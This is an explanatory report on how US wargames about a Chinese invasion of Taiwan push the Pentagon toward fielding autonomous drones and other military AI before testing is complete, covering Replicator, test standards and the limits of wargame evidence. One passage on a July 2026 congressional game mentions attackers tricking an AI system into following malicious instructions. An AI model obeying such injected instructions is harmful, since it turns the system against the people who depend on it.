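# How wargames and models of a future war create pressure to field military AI before it is ready

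## Wargames, military AI and what counts as deploying too early

A wargame is an exercise in which people take the sides in an imagined conflict and their decisions change what happens next. Armed forces use wargames to prepare for wars they have not fought, and for the United States the main one is a war with China over Taiwan. When a country's own side loses, analysts or commanders may propose artificial intelligence (AI) as the remedy, such as drones that keep attacking after the enemy has cut their radio links, or software that finds targets faster than a human staff can. Officials may then set a deadline for having it, in keeping with the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which puts speed first. The people who build and test the system have to meet that deadline, and cutting safety work is an obvious way to save time. None of these steps makes the next one inevitable, and the harm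 from shortening a test depends greatly on what the system is for.

### What happens in a wargame

According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, an event is a wargame if players make decisions, face resistance, and then have to respond to the consequences. The resistance usually comes from an opposing team, but it can also come from scarce supplies or bad information.

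In one turn of an invented game, the blue team, which plays its own country's side, has to get four supply ships through a strait to an island garrison. It sends 40 armed, uncrewed boats ahead to clear the way. In another room, the red team, which plays the adversary, jams the radio links to the boats and sends out missile craft from behind a line of fishing vessels. The adjudicator, a person or rule set, then decides what each move achieves. It decides that half the boats keep working without a link, rolls dice for the missile attack and tells the blue team that two supply ships have sunk. The blue team starts the next turn with two supply ships and a garrison short of ammunition, and the red team has learned that jamming works.

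The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) names other ways to reach that result. In free adjudication, experts use their professional judgement, so a retired naval officer might decide how the boats fared. Rigid adjudication follows rules and data fixed in advance. Semi-rigid adjudication lets the adjudicator overrule what the rules produce, and in consensual adjudication, players and adjudicators settle the outcome by discussion. With any of these methods, somebody has to supply a figure for how the boats perform under jamming, although nobody has yet sailed them in those conditions.

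The people who run the game can also limit what the red team may do, so that play reaches the questions they care about. (Usage varies here. The British handbook reserves "red team" for a group that challenges plans and assumptions, and its name for the opposing players is the "red cell".)

A simulation is a computer model that works out the course of a battle or campaign from stated assumptions, with or without human players. It can be used within a wargame to do the adjudicator's calculations. If software also makes all the decisions, NATO's wargamers don't count the event as a wargame. The practical difference is that an analyst can run a simulation thousands of times and change one assumption at a time, whereas a wargame never turns out the same way twice because players make different choices even from an identical start.

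A field exercise uses real troops and equipment. Peter Perla, who wrote a standard book on wargaming, excludes the operations of actual forces from his definition of a wargame, which the Naval Postgraduate School quotes. NATO's handbook distinguishes the two by purpose. An exercise usually shows how well people follow their training and plans, while a wargame encourages them to try something else. The categories can overlap. Perla's definition would include a headquarters exercise whose troops exist only in a computer, and the British handbook describes the US Navy's fleet exercises of the 1920s and 1930s as "live wargames". The distinction still matters for questions about new equipment, because only a field exercise uses the machine itself in real weather.

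Wargames can teach their players or inform a decision. Those meant to inform a decision, called analytic wargames, have a sponsor, the senior officer or official who brings the problem and will use the results. The British handbook lists among their uses exploring how science and technology might give a competitive advantage, so these games can influence purchases. It also gives an early example of a lost game that changed policy. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game only 22 were running by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and Germany won before Britain could intervene. The army then reworked its mobilisation and crossing plans. Planners already knew how to check those changes, which mostly involved ships and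 timetables, but new software is harder to check.

### Three kinds of military AI

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that "military AI" covers so many different systems that a criticism of one often fails to apply to another. They want people to avoid the word "AI" in these debates as far as possible. That may be unrealistic, but deploying too early carries different risks for autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and general-purpose language models.

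Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) reproduces this definition, which includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. Under the same policy, a semi-autonomous weapon is designed to attack only targets that an operator has selected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, states have not agreed on an international definition, and the American one depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

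No person checks an autonomous weapon's decision to fire, so a mistake can lead directly to a shot. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a paper on the ethics of developing such weapons, describes current systems as brittle, meaning that they work badly outside the circumstances they were programmed for, and adds that operators may not notice when this happens. If two sides' systems react to each other, a small accident could escalate before people can step in.

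A decision-support system analyses information and proposes targets or plans for people to approve. Such systems have existed since the 1970s. Early ones used hand-built decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from data. Wood and colleagues discuss the example of MetaConstellation, a product of the software company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and its models detect and track objects such as vehicles and buildings. An error in a system like this hurts nobody until a person acts on it, so haste should be less dangerous here, provided people check the output carefully. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, weakens that protection. Developers in a hurry might test the software properly without finding out how a tired officer responds to it after dozens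 of recommendations in one night.

General-purpose language models produce and analyse text, and often computer code. Vendors offer them to armed forces for writing briefings and reports. AI is also spreading through military work far removed from weapons. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026. A month later the Pentagon announced a pilot programme that will use AI to manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information, as Lawrence reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The likely failures in such work are mundane, such as a wrong summary or flawed code, but they matter when someone relies on the summary or runs the code. A language model also has no fixed task, so testers cannot be sure what to test it for, and staff can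 move it from drafting memos to sorting intelligence without building a new system.

The categories overlap. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the official definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets, not only the drone that delivers the explosive. It also describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July 2026, criticizes people for routinely using the various terms for autonomous weapons interchangeably. One way to classify a doubtful case is to ask what a person still does between the software's output and the shot. If an officer clears each target within seconds and has no information beyond that output, the label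 "decision support" is a poor guide to the risk.

### Test and evaluation

Test and evaluation determines, before and after fielding, whether a system performs safely and reliably in the conditions where it is used. It includes verification, in which engineers check that the system meets its specification, and validation, in which they check that the specification serves what the user needs. The invented boats could pass verification by spotting missile craft in clear daylight, as the contract demanded, but fail validation because the navy needs them at night.

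The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, separates the data used to build and test a machine-learning model into several sets. Developers train the model on one set, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers to measure the finished model. The testers also keep an independent set that the developers never see. It contains unfamiliar examples and may contain faulty inputs, because a model can do well on examples like those it learned from and badly on others.

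The usual scores need careful interpretation. Suppose testers show the boats' recognition software 100 vessels, of which 20 are missile craft. The software flags 25 as missile craft and is right about 15 of them.

- Recall is the share of real missile craft that it finds: 15 out of 20, or 75%.
- Precision is the share of its alarms that are right: 15 out of 25, or 60%.
- Accuracy is the share of all vessels that it labels correctly. It also cleared 70 harmless vessels, so this comes to 85 out of 100, or 85%.

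Ten of the 25 vessels on the target list could be harmless even with a figure of 85%, which would look respectable in a briefing.

Testers evaluate the model first, then the whole system. Engineers may have to compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, which can change how it behaves, so testers have to evaluate it again on that computer. They also study whether operators can predict what the system will do, recognise odd behaviour and react in time. Operational testing then puts real users into realistic scenarios. Separate tests measure how well the system survives attack, including attempts to deceive the software or corrupt its data.

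Some conditions are too rare or too dangerous to stage, so testers simulate them with the same tools wargamers use. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes live simulation (real people, real equipment), virtual simulation (real people, simulated equipment) and constructive simulation (both simulated). Tests of military AI mix all three, so a test report can rest partly on simulated results.

Even then, testers cannot try an AI-enabled weapon in every situation it might face. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* describes the range of possible situations as immense, if not infinite. Testers therefore also try to make sure that a system fails without causing harm or wrecking the wider operation, and their work continues after fielding. Under the American manual, they must be able to detect data drift, which happens when the world stops resembling the data the model learned from.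 Programme managers must set criteria for when a fielded system needs new tests, and testers must support ways to switch it off or return to an earlier version. Directive 3000.09 also requires testers to check that critical safety features have not degraded after a software change.

The manual has one large gap, which is that it excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it mature. The US Department of Defense wrote the manual mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples.

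### When deployment is premature

Deploying a system too early means putting it into operational use before its likely failures are known well enough for the task it is given. Completion of testing cannot be the standard, because if testing continues throughout a system's life, every system in service would count as deployed too early. A calendar date is no better as a standard.

Under that definition, whether a system is ready depends largely on the task. The US Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes task-based certification, in which testers break a mission into smaller tasks, certify the system for those it has shown it can perform, and withhold certification where the evidence is insufficient. Human operators earn qualifications in much the same way. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* endorses a similar scheme from earlier work on testing, with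 a comparison to medical residents, who are given riskier unsupervised work in stages.

So early fielding need not be premature. After a few weeks of trials, a navy might reasonably use the boats to patrol its own harbour, unarmed and with an operator on the link. It would be premature, on the same evidence, to arm those boats and send them into a crowded strait under jamming.

A system also does not have to be free of faults to be ready. If testers know that the software mistakes fishing boats for missile craft at night, a commander can keep the boats in port after dark. The trouble comes from failures that nobody looked for, or that testers found but operators never heard about.

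Whether a system performs "well enough" remains a judgement. According to the US Department of Defense's summary, Directive 3000.09 requires that a weapon has demonstrated "appropriate" performance and reliability under realistic conditions, which is also open to interpretation. An error rate that is tolerable in software for sorting supply requests may be intolerable in a weapon. Task-based certification reduces the scope for disagreement but does not eliminate it. The guidebook's own list of drawbacks includes the time it takes to build realistic scenarios and some subjectivity in grading complex decisions.

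The judgement can also go out of date. A software update, a new theatre or an enemy with a different jammer can make a system's behaviour much less well understood, and testers then have to repeat at least part of their work. For example, a navy that has certified its boats for the Baltic in summer does not yet know how they will behave in the South China Sea.

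## How a lost wargame becomes a demand for AI

The process that turns a lost wargame into a weapons programme starts before anyone plays, when planners choose a scenario and set its conditions, such as how many days the defenders have. After the defeat, somebody proposes a remedy. If senior officials accept it, they write a requirement, the armed forces' formal statement of a capability they need, then find money and set a date. The early steps are fairly well known for the American games about Taiwan because generals and analysts have discussed them in public. The later steps are less clear because the Pentagon keeps most of its plans secret and officials usually have several reasons for starting a programme.

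### The Taiwan scenario and its conditions

David Ochmanek, a former Pentagon official for force planning, works at RAND, a research institute that runs many simulations with the US Air Force. According to The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*, he said in 2022 that planners use an invasion of Taiwan as their main scenario because China has repeatedly said it wants the island back, by force if necessary, and because the defenders would have very little time. It's normal to plan around a hard case, but if planners pick one partly for its time pressure, the games will tend to favour whatever works fast.

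In Ochmanek's account, the defenders have to find and sink hundreds of ships carrying troops across the strait, and three conditions limit how they can do it.

- **Time.** The United States and its allies may have only a week to ten days to defeat the invasion before they have to accept it as an accomplished fact. Forces that need a month to arrive don't count.
- **No air superiority.** Chinese missiles on the mainland and on ships threaten any aircraft over the strait, so crewed planes can't circle there looking for targets. Neither can the large, slow drones that the United States flew over Iraq and Afghanistan.
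- **Jammed communications.** China would attack satellites and jam radio links. Ochmanek thought it impractical to have people remotely pilot hundreds or thousands of drones under those conditions.

Each condition rules out a familiar way of doing the job, leaving only a large number of cheap aircraft that can search, share data and recognise ships without a pilot. Autonomy therefore looks necessary, not just useful. But the argument depends on those conditions. If the satellite links survived, operators could fly many of the drones themselves, and with two months to respond, the United States could bring up much more of its existing force.

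Players have disputed some of these conditions. In 2022 the think tank CNAS ran a Taiwan game for NBC News in which China began by striking American bases, including those in Japan. Members of the blue team thought this was unrealistic and expected China to build up more gradually. Lieutenant General Clint Hinote, then head of strategy for the Air Force, replied that the scenario resembled what the Air Force saw in its own, more detailed games.

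### The joint game of October 2020

In October 2020 the Pentagon tested its draft Joint Warfighting Concept, which describes how the armed services should fight together, in a classified wargame that included a battle for Taiwan. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told an industry audience the following July that the concept had "failed miserably". Defense One's *‘It Failed Miserably’* reports his explanation that the blue team gathered its ships and aircraft to support each other, which made them easy targets for long-range missiles, and lost access to its networks almost at once. The concept had assumed that American forces would have plentiful information throughout the battle, as they had since the 1991 Gulf War, and the red team had studied that way of fighting for years.

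The Joint Chiefs then overhauled the concept. In July 2021 Hyten issued four directives, which Defense News described as addressed to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the body of senior officers that oversees the development of new capabilities. They covered:

- contested logistics, meaning ways to deliver fuel and supplies under attack;
- joint fires, in which scattered units from different services strike together under one command;
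- Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a network to connect everyone's sensors and weapons through what Hyten called a "combat cloud";
- information advantage, which he described as the sum of the other three.

This is the best-documented link between a lost Taiwan game and official demands for new technology, because the officer who signed the directives explained them by the defeat. The link is to networks, however, and none of the four directives, as Hyten described them, ordered autonomous weapons. Demand for networks leads to demand for AI because a network that collects data from every sensor produces far more than a human staff can read. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense from 2021 to 2025, and her speechwriter Aaron Sherman later made this connection in *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026). *Move Fast and Scale* called AI software vital to effective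 command and control, and cited the first working version of JADC2, announced in February 2024, as a return on the department's investments in data and AI.

One of the four answers to the blue team's loss of its network was, oddly, a more ambitious network. Hyten's response to this problem was that units should fight disconnected on orders they already had, reconnect briefly to exchange information, and then disappear again. CNAS's *Confronting Chaos* (2021) questioned this approach. It accepted that the defeat mattered a great deal but criticized the Pentagon for treating technology as a cure for every problem. It recommended that the Pentagon stop trying to connect every sensor to every weapon, connect enough of them to work under attack, and train commanders to cope with confusion. People who agreed about why the blue team lost could therefore still disagree about how much technology to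 buy.

Hyten's schedule for the new concept was unhurried. He wanted forces ready to fight under it by 2030, using many weapons they already had. He was more impatient about software. After the requirements council visited technology companies in April 2021, he contrasted firms that deliver software every day with his own struggle to get it every four years.

### The Air Force game of 2020

The Air Force won its own two-week Taiwan game that same autumn, after losing the previous two games. In 2018 it used roughly its existing force in an easier South China Sea scenario and lost in record time. In 2019 it tried two different mixes of aircraft over Taiwan and lost again, although officials thought they were getting closer. In RAND's *Can Cheap Drones Be the Answer to Tensions in the Taiwan Strait?* (2023), Hinote said of more than a decade of such games that the Air Force was not only losing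 but "losing the wargames faster".

For the 2020 wargame, Hinote's team designed a different force, which Defense News (2021) described. Many small, inexpensive drones flew over the strait and shared data with one another, forming a sensing grid. A few carried weapons that could hit small ships. Because they flew only a short distance from Taiwan, each needed little more than one or two sensors and a radio, and Hinote said the Air Force could buy hundreds. Other drones accompanied crewed fighters into defended airspace. A third type flew from Guam with bombs or missiles and was cheap enough that commanders could afford to lose some.

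The officer commanding the red team at first declined to invade when he saw the board, saying it would not be rational for China to attack that force. He went ahead because the organisers wanted a battle. The force was meant to deter a war, so his hesitation may have been a better result than the victory that followed, though it reflected one American officer's guess about what Beijing would decide.

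Defense News called the victory "pyrrhic". The blue team confined the Chinese landing force to a single area of Taiwan but lost many people and aircraft. Hinote said the Air Force's losses were an "order of magnitude" lower than in the 2018 game.

Besides the drones, the 2020 force had a new fighter, cargo planes that dropped pallets of missiles, extra airfields stocked in advance, and command teams of five to 30 people who could take over if headquarters fell. The planners assumed that Taiwan would spend more on defence and that JADC2 already worked, so the idea for JADC2 didn't come from the October defeat. Many of the key technologies were neither in production nor in the Air Force's plans. Because so much changed at once, no one can tell from the result how much of the improvement came from the sensing grid.

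The Air Force openly planned to use the findings to win support in Congress for retiring old aircraft and paying for new ones. It invited staff from the congressional defence committees to help shape and interpret the game. Hinote said the fighters then leaving the factory were not worth including in these scenarios. The sponsor of a game like this sincerely believes the findings and also benefits from them.

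The method is still in use. In April 2026 the Mitchell Institute, which is part of the Air & Space Forces Association, published the results of a game with about 60 participants, including industry officials. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* reported that one blue team had the forces the Air Force would have in ten years under current plans. The other had fewer fighters in total but more bombers and more drones designed to accompany crewed aircraft. When a game compares forces this way, any difference in how the teams perform becomes an argument about what to buy.

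### RAND's mesh of 1,000 drones

Ochmanek's 2022 talk described a larger version of the sensing grid, which RAND had studied in simulations, some of them with the Air Force. It works roughly like this:

1. About 1,000 uncrewed aircraft fly over Taiwan and the strait at just under the speed of sound, ahead of the crewed fighters. Designers make them look like F-35 fighters on radar, so Chinese missile crews see a screen full of possible targets.
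2. The crews can shoot, and use up expensive missiles on cheap aircraft. If they hold fire, the drones find their ships. Some drones also carry jammers.
3. When one drone detects what might be a warship, others look at it from different angles and share their data. Recognition software turns the combined data into a proposed target.
4. Crewed fighters use this information with their own radars switched off, which makes them harder to detect.
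5. As a missile arrives, the mesh assigns it to a ship and can guide it to a particular point on the hull.

A person still launches the missile, but in this description software picks the ship and steers the missile. Unless a person approves the target between the third and fifth steps, the system as a whole meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon, even though most of the drones carry no explosives.

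Jamming is the obvious threat to such a mesh. RAND researchers compared how eight classes of radio would perform against jammers of different strengths and at different distances. Assuming that no drone would be more than ten kilometres from its neighbour, they concluded that radios in the frequency bands used for 5G could keep the drones connected even under very intensive jamming. The drones would process most data on board, so each link would need to carry only about a tenth of a megabyte per second.

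By Ochmanek's own account, the adjudicators of one Air Force game were sceptical, and one asked him who would command hundreds of drones. He replied that it would be whoever commands the 10,000 Uber drivers in Manhattan, by which he meant software. The comparison is fair for dispatching, but it leaves out the jamming and enemy fire that the drones would face.

Cost is a large part of the appeal. According to the 2023 RAND commentary, a cheap drone for watching the strait costs around $500,000, and the Chinese missile needed to destroy it costs a few million dollars. At that price, a fleet of 1,000 drones costs $500 million. If each missile costs $3 million and never misses, shooting down the whole fleet costs China $3 billion.

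According to The War Zone, RAND's simulations made large numbers of such drones look essential to winning. A RAND commentary published in June 2023 reported that Hinote was nonetheless unsure whether change would come quickly enough, because the sense of urgency had not yet reached every level.

### Replicator

Two months later, on 28 August 2023, Hicks announced Replicator, a plan for the Pentagon to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems in more than one domain, such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months, which made August 2025 the deadline. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) quotes Hicks as saying they would help overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

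Hicks and Sherman's insider history traces the goal and the date to June 2023, when Hicks's adviser Joy Shanaberger suggested concentrating on one "big bet" that could deliver quickly and show a cynical bureaucracy that change was possible. The small team first presented the plan as a "Trojan Horse" and later called it "The Thing". Hicks chose uncrewed systems because she had long thought the services were neglecting them. Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war over Taiwan, had also recently asked for them and put them at the top of a list it wanted accelerated.

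The 24-month deadline came at least as much from the budget calendar as from any estimate of when China might attack. Hicks saw the five-year plan starting in fiscal year 2025 as the Biden administration's last major chance to fund autonomy, and Congress would need to see progress before then. Her team checked what the services already had under way and judged that thousands of systems were feasible in that time.

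With a date fixed, the team shortened the requirement step, in which officials confirm what commanders need and choose systems to meet it. This normally takes one to two years, but for Replicator they had to finish it between late September and December 2023. They held joint secure calls instead of passing a memo from office to office. Hicks called it malpractice to build fighter jets before the design is finished, but insisted that Replicator was different, and much of the time saved does seem to have come from cutting paperwork. But technical judgement was also under pressure. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the initiative was expected to accelerate hard decisions about which AI was mature and trustworthy enough to deploy, including in weapons.

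Hicks and Sherman compare Replicator with an earlier crash programme, in which Defense Secretary Robert Gates rushed mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan. Casualties in those vehicles were about 75% lower than in the Humvees they replaced. The comparison gives only limited support for speed because, as Hicks and Sherman acknowledge, the vehicles, unlike autonomous drones, were a ready-made product that used no emerging technology.

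Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, and units received the first deliveries in May 2024. The systems the Pentagon has named include the Switchblade 600, a small drone that explodes on its target, and several surveillance drones. A second group, announced in November 2024, put more emphasis on software that lets different drones work together.

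The programme missed its target, as far as outsiders can tell. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) reported that troops had received hundreds of systems by the deadline. T.S. Allen, who had directed the work until earlier that summer, said that thousands more were on contract and still being produced. The headline of Maher's (2025) report on his remarks, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, was more positive than the number delivered. The exact figure is classified, and Hicks and Sherman, who left office in January 2025, write that they can't say whether industry delivered enough in time. Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that the larger aim was to change how the Pentagon buys equipment, and that the programme succeeded in this.

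The missed date is some evidence against the simplest worry about deadlines, that officials will put every system into service on the due date whatever its condition. It is little evidence about the condition of the hundreds of systems that did arrive. The Congressional Research Service asked whether they can fly far enough for operations in the Pacific and whether they can cope with the weather there. The Pentagon's inspector general began looking into both questions in 2024.

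In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command. Trimble, in *Debrief*, put the group's starting budget at $225 million. The administration requested $54.6 billion for DAWG for fiscal year 2027, more than 50 times what Replicator had cost. This was the first budget after the AI strategy that put speed first. DefenseScoop (2026) reported a total request of more than $70 billion for drones and defences against them.

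Congress had not agreed to anything like this by August 2026. Most of DAWG's money was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by simple majority (Breaking Defense, 2026). Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) reported that none of the congressional spending bills included the reconciliation funds. The House Appropriations Committee put $1 billion for DAWG in its bill, which would still be more than four times the group's starting budget and about as much in one year as Replicator spent in two.

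### How far the games caused the programmes

The evidence for causation gets weaker further along the chain from a lost wargame to a demand for AI. Hyten said publicly that the October 2020 defeat led to a new concept and, through it, to the four directives. Work on the concept had begun before the game, and the defeat changed its direction. Air Force officials used the losses of 2018 and 2019 to design the force they played in 2020, and hoped the result would influence the fiscal 2023 budget.

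The documents support a weaker link between wargames and Replicator. Hicks and Sherman do not present a wargame as the trigger. They credit China's military growth, Indo-Pacific Command's requests and years of frustration with slow purchasing. Pentagon officials also told congressional researchers that they were drawing on the example of Ukraine, which was using up to 10,000 cheap drones a month by outside estimates. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who helped judge whether Replicator was feasible, had also already argued for large numbers of cheap, precise weapons for a decade.

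The games are indirectly linked to Replicator through the Joint Warfighting Concept. The October 2020 game reshaped the concept, and Hicks and Sherman call the concept's development critical to Replicator. Indo-Pacific Command's request may also have been based on classified games, which would be a second link. Replicator closely resembles what Hinote and Ochmanek had been recommending, though similar ideas were circulating widely by 2023.

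On this evidence, the games probably helped persuade officials that cheap autonomous systems were worth having, and gave supporters vivid arguments for them. It's much harder to show that the Pentagon would have skipped Replicator without the games, because the war in Ukraine alone might have been enough to prompt it.

### How the results reach Congress and the public

Most people hear only that the United States lost. In November 2024, about two months before he became defense secretary, Pete Hegseth said of the Pentagon's games against China that "we lose every time". The Air Force did win a game in 2020, but only with aircraft that did not exist. Hegseth's remark also leaves out facts a listener would need to judge the losses, such as the year each game was set in and the forces each side had.

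The Overmatch brief, a classified assessment by the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's office for long-term comparisons with rivals, reached the public in a similar way. The office gave it to senior White House officials, and in December 2025 a *New York Times* editorial described some of its contents. According to Taipei Times, the brief covers China's ability to destroy American military assets and the choke points in American supply chains. The editorial argued that the United States relies too heavily on expensive, vulnerable weapons while its adversaries field cheap and advanced ones. It opposed enormous new budgets and called for spending existing money more carefully. The administration's request for DAWG four months later went against that advice, which suggests that a wargame defeat does little to determine the size of the response.

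Lawmakers sometimes play the games themselves. On 21 July 2026 CSIS ran one for members of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* describes a scenario set in the summer of 2027, when China begins a huge military exercise around Taiwan that amounts to a quarantine. Hackers then attack the American ports, railways and airports that troops would need in order to deploy. Some attacks use AI, for example to interfere with the systems that route supplies, and in the last one the attackers trick an AI system into following malicious instructions. The players had to decide which networks to defend first, and whether moving forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

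An AI agent trained on public material about American and Chinese cyber strategy simulated the attacks. According to CSIS's event notice, *Opening Remarks* (2026), the game would examine what happens if China obtains AI as capable as Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding software flaws. After the game, Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members taking part, said it was time to gain a "decisive American lead in the AI race". His statement was published with the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026).

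McCaul's conclusion may be right, but the game could not have tested it, because the organisers assumed that China had powerful AI and the players' task was to protect railways and ports. The need for better passwords and spare routing systems would have been an equally natural lesson. McCaul did draw other lessons, including that Taiwan is badly prepared for cyberattacks. Still, the closed-door game was followed by a public statement about the AI race, which shows how easily a scenario about something else can lead to a demand for speed.

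### The 2027 date

The summer of 2027 was a deliberate choice. Xi Jinping reportedly directed his armed forces to be ready to take Taiwan by force that year, as the Arizona Daily Star noted in its report on an earlier game for the House China committee. That game was played in April 2023 and set in April 2027. In March 2021, Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of Indo-Pacific Command, had warned that China might try to take Taiwan within six years, or by 2027.

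Discussing the 2022 CNAS game in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In CNAS-Led Taiwan Wargame, No Air Superiority, No Quick Win*, the retired Air Force general Mike Holmes said that the Pentagon used to set such games around 2030. Analysts brought the date forward because China's forces were improving faster than expected and its Communist Party would hold a congress in 2027. Holmes thought this made the games more realistic, since players used systems from the Pentagon's current five-year plan instead of imaginary ones. The earlier date also makes a cheap drone with new software look more attractive than a new bomber, because the drone might be ready for a war in 2027 and the bomber can't be.

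Armed forces prepare for many wars that their governments never start, so an order to be ready by a certain year is not a decision to attack in that year. A Chinese leader would also have to consider the likely losses, the economic damage and the chance of US intervention. American officials said as early as 2022 that reaching the 2027 goal would not automatically lead to an invasion. According to Defense One, US intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027 and still preferred to gain control without force, although Beijing refused to rule force out.

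CSIS set its July 2026 game in the summer of 2027 anyway. That's defensible, because even an unlikely invasion is worth rehearsing and intelligence agencies can be wrong. But treating that date as a deadline for new equipment leaves less time for testing. A drone needed by the summer of 2027 had about a year left for testing when the lawmakers played the game, compared with about six years for one needed by 2032.

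## What a wargame can and cannot show about an untried system

In every game about an invasion of Taiwan, the organisers decide before play begins that China will invade. Even if the blue team loses ten games in a row, the losses are evidence only of how a war might go, not of how likely one is. Nor can such a game show whether a system would have deterred the invasion. Organisers can even disregard evidence that war is less likely, as they did in the Air Force's 2020 game when the red commander was reluctant to attack.

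An official deciding how much testing to skip to field a new weapon sooner needs to know how likely a war is and how much the weapon would help in one. Wargames provide evidence only about the weapon's usefulness. If the weapon hasn't been built yet, that evidence is weak, because the game shows what would happen if its designers' guesses about the weapon were right.

### Where the performance figures come from

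David Ochmanek of RAND ran into this problem when he presented his mesh of 1,000 drones to the adjudicators of an Air Force game. According to The War Zone, he recalled that they were "a little bit skeptical about all the magic we were invoking". His comparison with Uber's dispatching software did little to address their doubts. RAND's study of eight classes of radio did more, because it gave an engineering estimate for one part of the concept that other people can check. A sceptic could buy similar low-power radios off the shelf, fly them ten kilometres apart and switch on a jammer.

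The radio study's conclusion, though, holds only for drones no more than ten kilometres from their neighbours, and the plan is to have China use up its missiles shooting at them. Suppose the 1,000 drones start out ten kilometres apart in a square grid, covering about 100,000 square kilometres. If China shoots down half of them and the rest spread out to cover the same area, the gaps grow to about 14 kilometres. The survivors could close up instead, but then they would watch only half as much sea. Good radios also wouldn't stop the software from mistaking a ferry for a destroyer.

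Small changes in assumed performance compound quickly in a system like this. Suppose an attack on a ship succeeds only if a drone survives long enough to see the ship, the radio link holds, the software recognises the ship, and the missile gets through. If the designers give each step a 90% chance, and the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 66% of the time. At 70% each, it succeeds 24% of the time. Either assumption would sound reasonable to the players, and the choice between them could easily decide who wins.

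Ochmanek acknowledged doubts about whether the technology was mature, but thought existing systems could overcome the main difficulties. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a Harvard study of the Replicator programme, is less optimistic, estimating that the fully autonomous weapons envisioned for Taiwan's defence are at least five years from being ready for operations. This estimate is somewhat more credible because the study supports Replicator and considers such weapons necessary.

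One of the study's reasons is a shortage of data. The United States has watched Chinese forces exercise, but not fight a large war, and according to the study, the intelligence from those exercises is not enough to train the weapons' software. Developers would have to add synthetic data, meaning computer-generated examples. If they train the software on artificial Chinese ships and analysts then test it against simulated ones, both sets of ships could contain the same error about what a Chinese ship looks like, and the test would miss it.

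### Blockade or invasion

A weapon's value in a game also depends on what the enemy is trying to do. The Belfer Center study considers a blockade China's most likely strategy against Taiwan. China would try to squeeze the island's trade without starting a shooting war. It would rely on its coast guard, maritime safety agency and maritime militia (civilian boats under state direction), with warships further out as a warning to other countries.

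A drone that picks its own targets is poorly suited to a blockade. The study expects American leaders to confine autonomous systems to jobs such as gathering intelligence or laying smart mines, because an attack could escalate the crisis and nobody can fully explain how the AI chooses. The same 1,000 drones might decide an invasion game but contribute very little to a blockade game. Planners have good reasons to study an invasion, the more dangerous case, but if they play only invasions, they will overestimate how useful the drones are across everything China might do.

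The Belfer study also conveniently assumes that American intelligence would give enough warning and would show whether a blockade or an invasion was coming. It concedes that without that warning, the Pentagon could probably get few autonomous weapons to the region. The study plans around 2027 to illustrate the most urgent threat, although it expects a blockade or invasion to be more likely after that year. That choice is reasonable as long as readers don't take the date for a forecast.

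### What CNAS concluded about drones

CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) took more of its evidence from real wars. Its researchers compiled a dataset of military drone transfers from 1995 to 2023 and studied how drones performed in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They also ran a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a scenario, to come up with ways of using drones over Taiwan. A game is a sensible way to do this because it can produce useful ideas even when it can't establish whether they would work.

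They concluded that unarmed drones had the greatest effect in recent wars, by finding targets and passing the locations to artillery or to other drones. They also concluded that affordable exploding drones with fairly simple autonomy might overwhelm the Chinese navy's air defences in the Taiwan Strait and damage or destroy the invasion fleet. Taiwan could add explosive boats and underwater drones, as Ukraine did in the Black Sea.

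The limits were mostly about distance and supply:

- Short-range drones would be hard to deliver once fighting began, so the United States would have to consider storing them on Taiwan in peacetime, which is politically risky.
- Drones that can cross the Pacific's distances will cost more than the ones Ukraine uses.
- Drones add to crewed aircraft, artillery and missiles but can't replace them, and would not win the war alone.
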